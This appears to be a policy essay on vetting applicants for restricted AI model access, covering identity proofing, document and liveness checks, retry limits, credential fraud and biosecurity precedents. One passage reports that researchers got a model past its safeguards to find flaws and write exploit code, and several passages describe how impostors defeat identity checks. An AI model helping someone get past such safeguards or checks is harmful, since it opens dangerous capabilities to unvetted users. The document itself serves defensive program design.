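Serial testing works better when the follow-up is much more accurate than the initial check. The committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph short of a full investigation. An access program has better options, since a reviewer can call the employer or interview the applicant. If reviewers have time to spend half an hour on each of 10,000 applicants, they could instead spend nearly ten hours on each of the 508 who fail an automated check. The automated check can then flag applicants fairly readily, because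 reviewers will correct most of its false refusals. But reviewers won't see the two malicious applicants who passed it, which is one reason to audit some approvals at random.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the checks are independent. Suppose one check examines an applicant's employment letter, and another confirms the applicant's job title by reading the same letter. A forgery that passes the first check will usually pass the second. If the second check catches only 10% of the malicious applicants who passed the first, expected false admissions fall from 2 to 1.8.

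The developer therefore needs to know how many bad applications the second check catches among those that passed the first. Its catch rate on all bad applications can be high even if it catches few of these. A second check adds most when it uses evidence the applicant didn't supply, such as a public register or a call to a number the developer found itself.

### Retries

The 20% chance of passing applies to each attempt. A malicious applicant who makes three independent attempts fails all of them 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and so gets in 49% of the time. About 5 of the 10 malicious applicants then get in, instead of 2. Retries also undo much of the benefit of adding a second independent check, because three attempts raise the expected number of false admissions from 0.4 to about 1.2.

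Honest applicants gain from retries too. If their failures were pure chance, only one or two of the 9,990 would fail three times in a row. But their failures are seldom pure chance. Someone who failed because of a blurry photograph will probably pass next time, but someone whose firm is too new will fail every time until the rule changes.

A waiting period slows a dishonest applicant but doesn't stop them. With Anthropic's seven-day wait, three attempts take two weeks. A cap on attempts is stronger, provided the developer counts by person and organization. If it counts by account, an applicant can reset the count by opening a new account. Reviewers can compare a new application with old ones only if the developer links applications that share an identity document, an employer, a payment method or a device.

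OpenAI originally let each ID verify one organization every 90 days, so one genuine ID could verify about four organizations a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization, and warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access (*API Organization Verification*). It also accepts any one phone number for verification at most three times. These rules limit how often somebody can reuse a real identity and how often they can try a false one.

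Strict limits on attempts also cause false refusals. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of a physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, and the organization then couldn't try again. According to the company's instructions, nobody can manually override a result. This is one user's account, but the mistake is easy to make. A fairer rule would let applicants replace an unreadable or wrongly formatted file a couple of times, and count an attempt only when the system has judged the evidence. Replacing a bad photograph of the same ID does little to help an impostor, because the ID hasn't changed.

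### Making access cost more than it is worth

The calculations so far assume that malicious applicants keep applying whatever the cost. Real applicants have limited budgets, so a check can also deter them if passing it costs more than the access is worth to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends KYC for AI models that could help with weapons, and describes it as a deterrent because bad actors must pass strict identity checks to gain access and the provider can later revoke that access.

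If each attempt costs $2,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, an adversary needs five attempts on average and should expect to spend $10,000. On RAND's scale of attackers, that is the whole budget of a skilled professional working alone. An amateur with $1,000 can't afford a single attempt, while a crime syndicate with $1 million would spend only 1% of its budget. Retry limits raise the cost per attempt if a failed attempt uses up an identity, because the adversary then has to buy or build another one.

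Some checks, such as phone verification, cost very little to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by phone. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules are stricter. Regulation can multiply the price of passing a check, but even the Japanese price wouldn't deter anyone who wanted a restricted model.

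The sellers can charge so little partly because one SIM card works on hundreds of platforms. Any other evidence that many services accept would probably be cheap for the same reason. Evidence that only one program accepts, such as a client's confirmation of a particular penetration test, is harder to produce in bulk because sellers can't spread the cost across many services.

The other half of the comparison is the value of access, which depends on the alternatives to the restricted model. Checks deter best when the model is only slightly better than those alternatives, but that is also when checks matter least. Revoking a user's access also loses its deterrent value if the user can immediately move to another provider, as Feldman and colleagues observe.

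A check can also deter people it couldn't catch, if they overestimate it. The National Research Council compares this to a burglar who stays away because of a sticker for an alarm that doesn't exist. It cites an experiment in which researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received it. Under ordinary questioning, 1 of 20 admitted it, compared with 13 of 20 when connected to a fake lie detector.

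Requiring a passport and a named employer might similarly discourage a curious outsider, even if nobody looked closely at either. I wouldn't rely on that deterrence, though, because the most dangerous applicants are the most likely to find out how the check really works. The committee found no direct research on how well polygraph screening deters spies.

### Where the arithmetic runs out

Making a check expensive to pass doesn't deter states. Founding a real company and running it for a year might cost several hundred thousand dollars, while RAND assumes a leading state service can spend $10 million on a standard operation. A check expensive enough to stop such a service would also be too expensive for an honest applicant.

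States also make the catch rate misleading, because the 80% is an average over whichever malicious actors applied. If nine of ten malicious applicants are opportunists and the tenth is an intelligence service, a check that stops eight of the opportunists but has no chance of stopping the service still has an 80% catch rate. The National Research Council noted that the incentive to beat a test grows with the damage a successful spy could do. A developer should expect a lower catch rate at its top tier than it measured at the bottom one, even with the same check.

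For the most harmful uses, such as help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, one false admission may be too many. Two independent checks left 0.4 expected false admissions. Each of the 10 malicious applicants still has a 4% chance of getting in, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%. To bring it below 1%, the developer would need to catch 99.9% of malicious applicants. Five independent checks like the ones above would do that, but they would also refuse about 2,260 honest people, and five truly independent checks would be very hard to find.

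At that level, the developer has to reduce the harm a wrongly admitted user can do. It can withhold the ability altogether, give users results without direct access to the model, or limit how much any one account can do before a person reviews it. The committee similarly welcomed security measures at the weapons laboratories that relied less on screening employees, including changes that would make spying harder to carry out and easier to detect.

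## Verifying a person's identity

Identity proofing is usually the first check an individual applicant faces, and developers tend to hand it to a vendor. OpenAI uses Persona to verify individual applicants to its cyber program, and Anthropic uses Persona when it asks Claude users to prove who they are. Even if the vendor does this well, the developer may know less than it thinks about who will use the account.

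### What identity proofing establishes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US government's rules for proving identity online. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide the job into three steps. Resolution identifies the one real person the applicant claims to be. Validation confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person the government issued the documents to. The service then opens the account and sends a notice to a validated address. The notice may alert someone whose identity a stranger has used.

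The guidelines define three identity assurance levels, each building on the one before.

| Level | What it requires | What it is designed to resist |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Personal details that match authoritative or credible records | Automated mass enrollment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | More evidence, and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents |
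| IAL3 | An on-site session with a trained agent, who also records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Advanced forgery and theft, more elaborate deception |

An ID and a selfie sent from a phone can reach IAL2 at most. On-site proofing would be impractical for thousands of freelance bug hunters, but Anthropic's top cyber tier allows only 25 users per organization. Sending an agent to meet 25 people is a modest expense for access to that kind of model.

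Some honest applicants can't complete the standard process, perhaps because they have recently changed their name. NIST lets a trained "trusted referee" handle such cases, but it also says that all of a service's routes should give comparable assurance. If the exception route is easier, impostors will use it. OpenAI's ban on manual overrides avoids this problem but leads to some false refusals. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts contact the company, and its staff can look at the verification records on appeal.

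Even IAL3 only tells the developer who somebody is. NIST leaves the question of whether that person should have access outside the guidelines altogether.

### Checking the document

Document-checking software analyzes an image of an ID for signs of forgery or alteration. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven such systems in trials called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, using IDs from Maryland and California and fraudulent documents from its own investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones.

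Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* names two vendors that did well enough to identify themselves. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Incode's accepted 13.79%, about one in seven, and rejected 0.6%. In the invented program with 9,990 honest applicants, Microblink's system would turn away about 315 of them and Incode's about 60. A developer that chose the vendor with fewer customer complaints would have let in nearly 16 times as many forgeries.

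The department publishes results under aliases, so a developer should ask its vendor whether it took part and under which alias. Good results wouldn't show that the vendor can verify applicants from all over the world, because the test covered licenses from only two US states. A developer with international applicants would need a similar test using documents from their countries.

Passports with a chip allow a better check than judging whether a photograph of the plastic page looks right. The chip holds a facial image and personal data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and software can verify the signature, as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains. But a valid signature proves only that a government issued the passport, not who is holding it. An intelligence service may also be able to get its officers real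 passports in false names.

Anthropic accepts physical passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. That is fair to applicants who don't own a passport, but it lets an impostor choose whichever document is easiest to fake. For higher tiers, a program could reasonably require anyone with a suitable passport to have its chip read, and anyone without one to join a video call.

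### Matching the document to a live person

The next step is to compare the face on the document with a selfie. The best systems are very good at this. Homeland Security tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five met all the department's goals. One vendor, Paravision, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people.

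That figure is for randomly chosen impostors, but real ones can choose whose document to use. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Shufti, another leading vendor, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons (one in 5,000), according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Look-alikes are a minor worry with a vendor that accurate, but quality varies enormously, and three of the 16 systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs.

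A matching face could still be a printed photograph or a mask. Engineers call the use of such props a presentation attack. Liveness detection checks for these attacks by asking the user to do something, such as turn their head (active), or by analyzing an ordinary selfie (passive). The Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive systems. Identy.io's active system accepted none of the attacks but wrongly rejected real people 6% of the time. None of the other 17 systems met more than one of the department's performance goals.

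In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the verification software. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI, have made these attacks a more serious problem. A system that reliably spots masks may fail to detect injected video, so injection needs a separate test. The European standard for identity proofing requires independent testing against injection, and NIST added protections against it to its rules in 2025. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for assessing vendors against the new NIST rules, as Biometric Update reported. A developer without in-house specialists can therefore ask vendors for a certificate showing that they meet the current version of those rules.

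### Checking sanctions lists

Once the developer has a verified name and date of birth, it checks them against government sanctions lists. US law generally forbids American companies to do business with people on the Treasury's main list, so they effectively have to do this. The check is cheap, and its main problem is false matches on common names, which a date or place of birth usually resolves.

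A clean result means the name isn't on the list. If an applicant has stolen someone's identity, the developer has checked the victim instead. The same is true of any criminal-record or credit check that starts from the name on the document. These checks all depend on the earlier steps, so they can't correct a mistake made there.

### When a real identity fronts for someone else

North Korea has used other people's identities to place thousands of skilled IT workers in remote jobs, many at US companies. Their pay funds its weapons programs. American helpers run what prosecutors call laptop farms. They receive the laptops that employers send to new hires and keep them running in their homes, so that the workers appear to be in the United States.

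The workers use "false, stolen, or borrowed identities", according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. That scheme, one of the largest, used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 US businesses. Three Justice Department announcements cover later sentences: *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026), and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026).

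| Defendant | Companies affected | Identities | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | Stolen from Americans and sold to workers | 60 months |
| Kejia Wang | More than 100 | More than 80, stolen | 108 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Same scheme | Same scheme | 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Stolen, including that of "Andrew M." | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | False and stolen | 18 months |

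Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. The damage went beyond wages in the Wang case, where an overseas conspirator took export-controlled technical data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Good identity proofing has a fair chance of catching a stolen identity, because the victim isn't cooperating and the impostor has to forge a document or get past the face match. An identity borrowed with its owner's consent is much harder to catch. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans, Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Paul Travis, who had lent their identities to workers they knew were abroad. Travis was on active duty in the US Army. When employers required drug tests, Travis and Salazar took them in person on the workers' behalf.

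Travis, whose document was genuine and whose face matched it, would have passed every check described so far. Travis would probably also have passed the on-site meeting that IAL3 requires, having been willing to turn up for a drug test. Travis received at least $51,397 over about three years, and Phagnasay earned only about $3,450. These payments give a rough price for a cooperative person with valid papers, which a criminal group, and certainly a state, could easily afford.

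A check that connected the person on the document to the work might have caught them. All three installed remote-access software on their employers' laptops without permission, and an employer that scanned its own machines could have found it. An AI developer doesn't own its applicants' computers, but it can require an approved organization to manage and inspect the computers that the organization's staff use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers the health of an individual applicant's device.

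When an individual applies for access to a powerful capability, the developer can check their identity and expertise in one video call. A reviewer matches the caller to the ID, then asks about the security work described in the application. Someone who has only lent their name would have to explain another person's work without notice. The call takes perhaps half an hour per applicant, so it suits the upper tiers or a random sample of the lower ones. It won't expose a front who is also a competent tester. A certificate can't replace the call, because Prince's company supplied workers who were supposedly "certified".

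### Tying the account to a hardware key

After approval, the developer needs some assurance that the person signing in is the one it verified. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to use a security key for this purpose. Biometric Update reported in July that the deadline for existing users was September 1, 2026, but OpenAI's more recent help page gives October 1.

When a user registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret that never leaves the device. At each sign-in, the site sends a new challenge, and the key signs it with the secret. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. An attacker also can't get in with just a stolen password or a recording of an earlier sign-in.

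OpenAI accepts only hardware keys that have current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for this kind of sign-in, and whose secret can't be exported. When the user registers a key, it must also provide signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm it is a hardware key. Passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager don't qualify. Many of them can sync between the owner's devices, so they might also be copied to somebody else's. A user may still keep one as the required second sign-in method.

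Account recovery is often the weakest part of a system like this, because an attacker can claim to have lost the key and ask for help. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or add a sign-in method. A user with no working key has to enter a recovery code saved earlier and then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice. But someone who loses all their keys and codes may lose the account permanently.

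Users must set up the key before they start identity verification. If they later lose access because they turned off the security settings, they must fix the settings and verify their identity again. An intruder who removed the key would therefore also have to pass the face match.

A user can still lend the key, and Travis could have registered one and mailed it abroad. A key also doesn't protect an account from malicious software on a computer where the user has already signed in.

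The key rule also covers only individuals. Organizations, which hold nearly all the Red access, go through separate onboarding. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the organization has registered. This ties access to the organization's network but doesn't identify the employee using the model, so the organization has to do that itself.

### The June 2026 nationality order

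In June 2026 the US government imposed a rule that depended on a fact Anthropic had never established about its users. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

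On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which the department uses to notify a specific company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the license requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

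Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said only that it had to do so to ensure compliance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, saying that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies,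 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company falls short, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

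The order's legal basis remains in doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether offering access to a model counts as an export. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

The dates don't support some users' suspicion that Anthropic's new identity checks were a way of enforcing the ban. Anthropic announced its work with Persona in April and updated its privacy policy on June 8, four days before the order. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the change affected a small subset of users and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Anthropic's current help page lists preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations as the purposes of identity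 checks. Legal obligations could in principle include a future nationality rule, but the page doesn't mention nationality.

The checks wouldn't have solved the problem. Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, which in most US states don't show citizenship, as Gizmodo pointed out. Passports are better but not conclusive, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, even though they carry foreign passports. Verifying every Claude account holder would also have missed the many users who never sign in to Anthropic because they reach the model through their employer's software or another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a rule like this one extends to all those connections.

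To remedy this, the government stopped asking about individuals and, in its June 26 letter, approved listed organizations together with their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. A program that keeps a current list of verified organizations and their named users could offer a regulator this arrangement on the first day. For its restricted tiers, a developer might also record citizenship or residence status where it could plausibly matter legally. It would be hard to justify collecting the same information from hundreds of millions of ordinary users in case the government asks.

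### Privacy and the risk of a breach

Identity checks leave the program holding copies of passports and photographs of faces that thieves would want. Stolen ID copies can be used for the kind of fraud that Didenko ran, and users can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Even without the photographs, a list of people approved to use offensive hacking tools would interest a foreign intelligence service.

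ID photos collected for verification can leak. In October 2025 the chat company Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor had used to review appeals over age checks. Anthropic says that Persona holds its users' IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them into its own systems or train models on them. This keeps the images away from most of Anthropic's staff, but it leaves one company holding a great many of them, since Persona also serves OpenAI, LinkedIn and Reddit. A forgery that gets past Persona for one developer may well get past it for another.

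Users also worry about what a vendor does with their data. According to Gizmodo, researchers found in 2026 that Persona had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and Discord dropped its plan to use the company. Comparing faces with a watchlist might catch a wanted person using somebody else's name, whom a name check would miss. But a developer that wants this check should tell applicants before they take the selfie.

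The simplest protection is to delete the images soon after the decision. The developer can keep the result, the date, the type of document and a scrambled form of the document number, made with a secret key, so it can detect when somebody tries to use the same ID twice. But if the developer later discovers a fault in its verification, as OpenAI did with some Daybreak Blue accounts, it can't recheck the deleted images and must ask people to verify again. For most tiers, that inconvenience seems smaller than the harm from a breach.

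Cryptographic credentials could remove the need to collect most of the images. A government or other trusted issuer signs facts about a person, who keeps them on a phone and reveals only the ones a service needs. Someone could prove they are over 18, or a US citizen, without handing over a name or a photograph. Mobile driver's licenses and the European Union's planned digital identity wallet work roughly like this. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". These would let people prove they are real, and let services limit how many accounts each person can open, without revealing who anyone is.

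NIST counts mobile driver's licenses as identity evidence, but Anthropic doesn't accept them, possibly because few countries issue them yet. Still, it is a little odd to accept a photograph of a plastic card but not data that the issuer has signed.

Full anonymity wouldn't suit a trusted-access program, though, because verification is partly meant to make attacks traceable to a person. As a compromise, the issuer could keep the real name and disclose it only under a court order, while the developer holds a pseudonym that it can suspend. That might be enough for a lower tier that unlocks very little, where requiring passports is hardest to justify. For working exploits, the developer should know the user's name, since it may need to call their employer within hours. A cryptographic credential would protect honest applicants' privacy, but a willing owner could lend it as easily as a passport,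 so it wouldn't stop people like Travis.

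## Verifying an institution and its stated purpose

After confirming an applicant's identity, a developer still has to find out whether the applicant works where they say they do, whether the employer agreed to the application, and whether the employer has a good reason to want the model. Applicants supply most of the evidence for all this themselves, so its value depends largely on whether a reviewer can confirm it with someone else.

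### What the programs ask for

Anthropic asks different kinds of Red Team Access applicants for different evidence. An in-house red team, meaning employees who attack their own company's systems to test them, has to show that the company runs a serious security program. It can show this with a current certificate under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, or with a bug bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The team also names its lead, gives its rough size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it offers some proof of skill, such as professional certifications, conference talks or a redacted test report.

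A penetration-testing firm needs only one proof, in its own name. This can be accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses testing firms; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; authority to assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws; or recent credit for finding a flaw that has a CVE number. An accreditation covers how a firm works, but a credit may show only that someone there once found a bug. Because a firm can qualify with the easiest proof, a reviewer who receives only a credit should ask for something more. Smaller firms with none of these proofs have to supply four other items together, so their applications may end up better documented.

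*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is OpenAI's application form for organizations that want to use its mainline models in the life sciences. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for the organization, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organization also warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, a named person responsible for insider threats, and basic controls against insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access.

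The mission requirement would catch an accounting firm that asked for help with virology. It is much less useful at a large university, whose mission covers almost any research. There a reviewer has to tie the request to a particular project, as Carter and Butchello recommend for the riskiest tools. A named grant is also easier to check than "vaccine research", which could describe thousands of projects, because the grant has a start date, a budget and a lead scientist.

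### Who stands behind each item

The items on these lists differ in who issues them and in whether a reviewer can go to that issuer.

| Evidence | Who issues it | Where a reviewer can confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation, FIRST membership | An independent body | The body's own directory | Whether the applicant speaks for the firm |
| Business registration | A government | The official company register | Whether the company does any security work |
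| ISO 27001 certificate | An auditor | The auditor | Whether the audit covered the team applying |
| Tester's certification | An examining body | The examiner's verification page | Whether the tester still works there |
| Research grant | A funder | The funder's database or staff | Whether the request belongs to that project |
| Client reference | A client | A call to the client | Whether the client is independent of the applicant |
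| Website, description of work | The applicant | Only against other evidence | Whether any of it is true |
| Attested controls, such as background checks | The applicant | An audit or a visit | Whether the controls exist |

Attestations are the weakest evidence, because the applicant only promises that something is true. Red Team Access depends on several, including promises that the organization controls its employees' devices and background checks its employees. OpenAI makes false information on its biology form a material breach of contract. That should discourage honest firms from exaggerating, and it gives OpenAI clear grounds to cut off an applicant that lies. But somebody who plans to commit a serious crime with the model won't worry much about breaching a contract.

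A developer can replace some attestations with technical conditions. Applicants for Defense Access attest that they change their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic's developer console enforces this by keeping a workspace inactive unless its keys expire within that time. The console can't show whether an applicant runs background checks, so the developer could ask which screening company the applicant uses and confirm with that company that the applicant has an account.

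Anthropic prefers links to public registries, certification directories and issuers' pages, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It accepts the applicant's own website for some items, including a page that lists the firm's certificates. Because the applicant wrote that page, a reviewer should still confirm the certificates with the auditor. The reviewer should find the auditor's contact details independently, since an applicant who fakes a certificate could also supply a fake contact to confirm it.

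### The man who ordered plague by mail

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of plague bacteria for about $300 from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest supplier of microorganisms. Harris inspected wells and tanks for Superior Labs, a food-testing company in Ohio, and had no permission to order such material.

*Lest We Forget* (Pravecek, 2011) gives a day-by-day account. On May 3, Harris telephoned the collection to open an account. He made his request on homemade letterhead, using the state laboratory license number of the company where he worked. He placed the order on May 5, and the collection shipped the vials on May 9. The next day he called to ask where they were, and a technician who found his manner odd alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Harris told the CDC that he was preparing for an imminent invasion from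 Iraq by rats carrying "supergerms". According to depositions reported by The Cincinnati Enquirer, the CDC called local health officials, who called the police. The police found the vials in his glove compartment.

The collection's paperwork had failed by then, and Harris was caught because he was impatient and an employee was alert. The license was real, and Harris worked for the company that held it. But nobody had confirmed that the company wanted plague bacteria or had authorized Harris to order them, and a call to its management would have settled both. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reports that Superior Labs fired Harris for using its certification without permission.

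Checking the name on the order could also have caught Harris. He said the bacteria were for his own company, Small Animal Laboratories, but the state office that issued the license could have confirmed that the number belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's instruction to match the name on each piece of evidence to the applicant guards against the same trick, provided reviewers compare the names with the issuer's records and not only with each other.

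Prosecutors then discovered that no federal law restricted possession of plague bacteria. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, they could charge Harris only with fraud, for misstating where the bacteria were going. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) recounts that the judge rejected an earlier plea deal capping his sentence at six months in jail, but later sentenced him to 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service. Tests showed that the bacteria he bought had lost much of their potency.

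Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the government to regulate transfers of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to public health. CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) set out the rules, which took effect in April 1997 and covered 24 infectious agents and 12 toxins. Both the sending and receiving laboratories had to register.

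Those rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received the agents, which left a large gap. A laboratory that already had plague in its freezer could keep it without registering. A December 2002 rule closed the gap by extending control to possession and use, and it added security risk assessments of individuals (Federal Register, 2002). The rule came after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI later blamed on Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with approved access. A trusted-access program would leave a similar gap if it checked new applicants but let existing customers keep capabilities they received before the checks began.

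### How select-agent registration works today

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now run the Federal Select Agent Program together. An institution that wants to work with a listed agent goes through these steps:

1. It applies to register, naming the agents it will hold, the rooms where it will keep them and the people who will use them.
2. It appoints a responsible official, who has the authority to act for the institution and must make sure it follows the rules.
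3. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of everyone who will have access, including the responsible official and, at most private companies, the owners. It looks for legal bars such as a felony conviction or involvement with terrorism. Each approval lasts up to three years.
4. Government inspectors visit to compare the institution's plans with its laboratories.
5. Before each shipment, the sender gets the government's authorization, which is available only if the recipient has registered for that agent.

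Authorization for each shipment would have stopped Harris's order, because the culture collection would have had to ask the government about him instead of relying on a letterhead. Feldman and colleagues point out that the institution itself also decides who gets access, so it can refuse someone the FBI has cleared.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 active risk assessments, about 39 people per institution, according to its annual report. It denied access to 18 people. That number may be low because few unsuitable people apply, knowing the FBI will check them, or because the assessment looks only for disqualifying records and misses most of the unsuitable people who do apply.

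Inspectors made 196 visits that year, nearly one for every registered institution. The program didn't suspend or revoke any registration, but it had two institutions on corrective action plans and referred 14 security matters to the FBI. The Federal Select Agent Program separately reported that in 2025 it finished 88% of inspection reports within its target of 30 business days. An AI company that promises most decisions in two weeks couldn't inspect every applicant this way, but it could inspect a small top tier of organizations. It might visit the office, meet the team and look at how staff sign in.

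Private companies can't ask the FBI for a security risk assessment of an applicant, but they can copy the role of responsible official. OpenAI similarly requires a named person to oversee access and asks to be told about suspected misuse within 24 hours. The role is more useful if that person has the authority to refuse a colleague's request and isn't the one requesting access.

### The laboratory in Reedley

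All of these checks depend on the laboratory registering. In December 2022, a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. It held a working laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the parasite that causes malaria.

The operator, Prestige Biotech, was registered in Nevada but had no license to do business in California. The CDC reported that it found no evidence of select agents. That November, a House committee criticized the agency for declining to test the samples, including the contents of a freezer labeled "Ebola". The select-agent program had never inspected the building because the building was not registered with it. There is no general federal license for private research laboratories, so a company that uses its own money and declares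 no select agents may never have a federal biosafety inspection.

An applicant may have a clean record only because nobody has inspected it. A search for past violations would have found nothing on the Reedley laboratory before the officer saw the hose. A reviewer needs evidence that someone has seen the place and knows what happens there. Local records can help, because a real laboratory usually needs a business license and a hazardous waste contract. If an unfamiliar biology company gives a street address, the reviewer can call the city's licensing office in a few minutes. Such a call might have exposed Prestige Biotech.

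Developers can't check applicants against the list of registered select-agent laboratories because the government doesn't publish it, for security reasons. Even if the list were public, being absent from it wouldn't count against an applicant, since most legitimate biology laboratories don't hold select agents.

### Genuine licenses based on false diplomas

Checking with the issuer also fails if somebody has deceived the issuer. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced charges against 25 people in Operation Nightingale, an investigation of three Florida nursing schools. People connected with the schools had sold more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts to buyers who hadn't completed the courses or clinical training.

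A nursing diploma alone qualifies someone to take the national licensing exam, but not to work as a nurse. Officials estimate that about 2,400 of the buyers passed the exam. They could then obtain genuine state licenses, and some found jobs in hospitals and nursing homes.

A hospital that checked one of these nurses with the state licensing board would have found a valid license, because the board had issued one. The exam tested the nurse's knowledge, but the board accepted the school's diploma as the only evidence of clinical training. The board might have caught the fraud by comparing each school's number of graduates with the number of students it could place in hospitals. An employer could have asked which hospital the nurse trained in and called it.

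A reviewer should find out what the issuer of each credential checked for itself. Some security certifications require candidates to break into test machines in a supervised exam, so they are good evidence of skill whatever the candidate's schooling. The value of an ISO 27001 certificate depends on the auditor who examined the organization, and the reviewer can check whether a national accreditation body recognizes that auditor as competent. Company registries often record what founders file without investigating it much, so a registration is good evidence that a company exists but poor evidence of what it does.

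The same problem can arise between AI access programs if one developer approves a firm partly because another already has. An earlier approval is useful only if the reviewer knows what evidence supported it.

### Letting institutions vouch for their researchers

The sponsorship scheme that Feldman and colleagues proposed in February 2026 would hand most of this work to research institutions. A scientist would apply through their own university, company or institute, which would also judge the proposed use and check government exclusion lists. The developer would keep a list of institutions whose approvals it accepts.

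Their main argument for the scheme is that institutions already know the researchers. A university has interviewed the researcher, reviewed the experiments and probably employs someone else who understands them, while a developer's reviewer has only a form and perhaps half an hour. The scheme also needs no new law, so any company that provides a biological model online could adopt it now.

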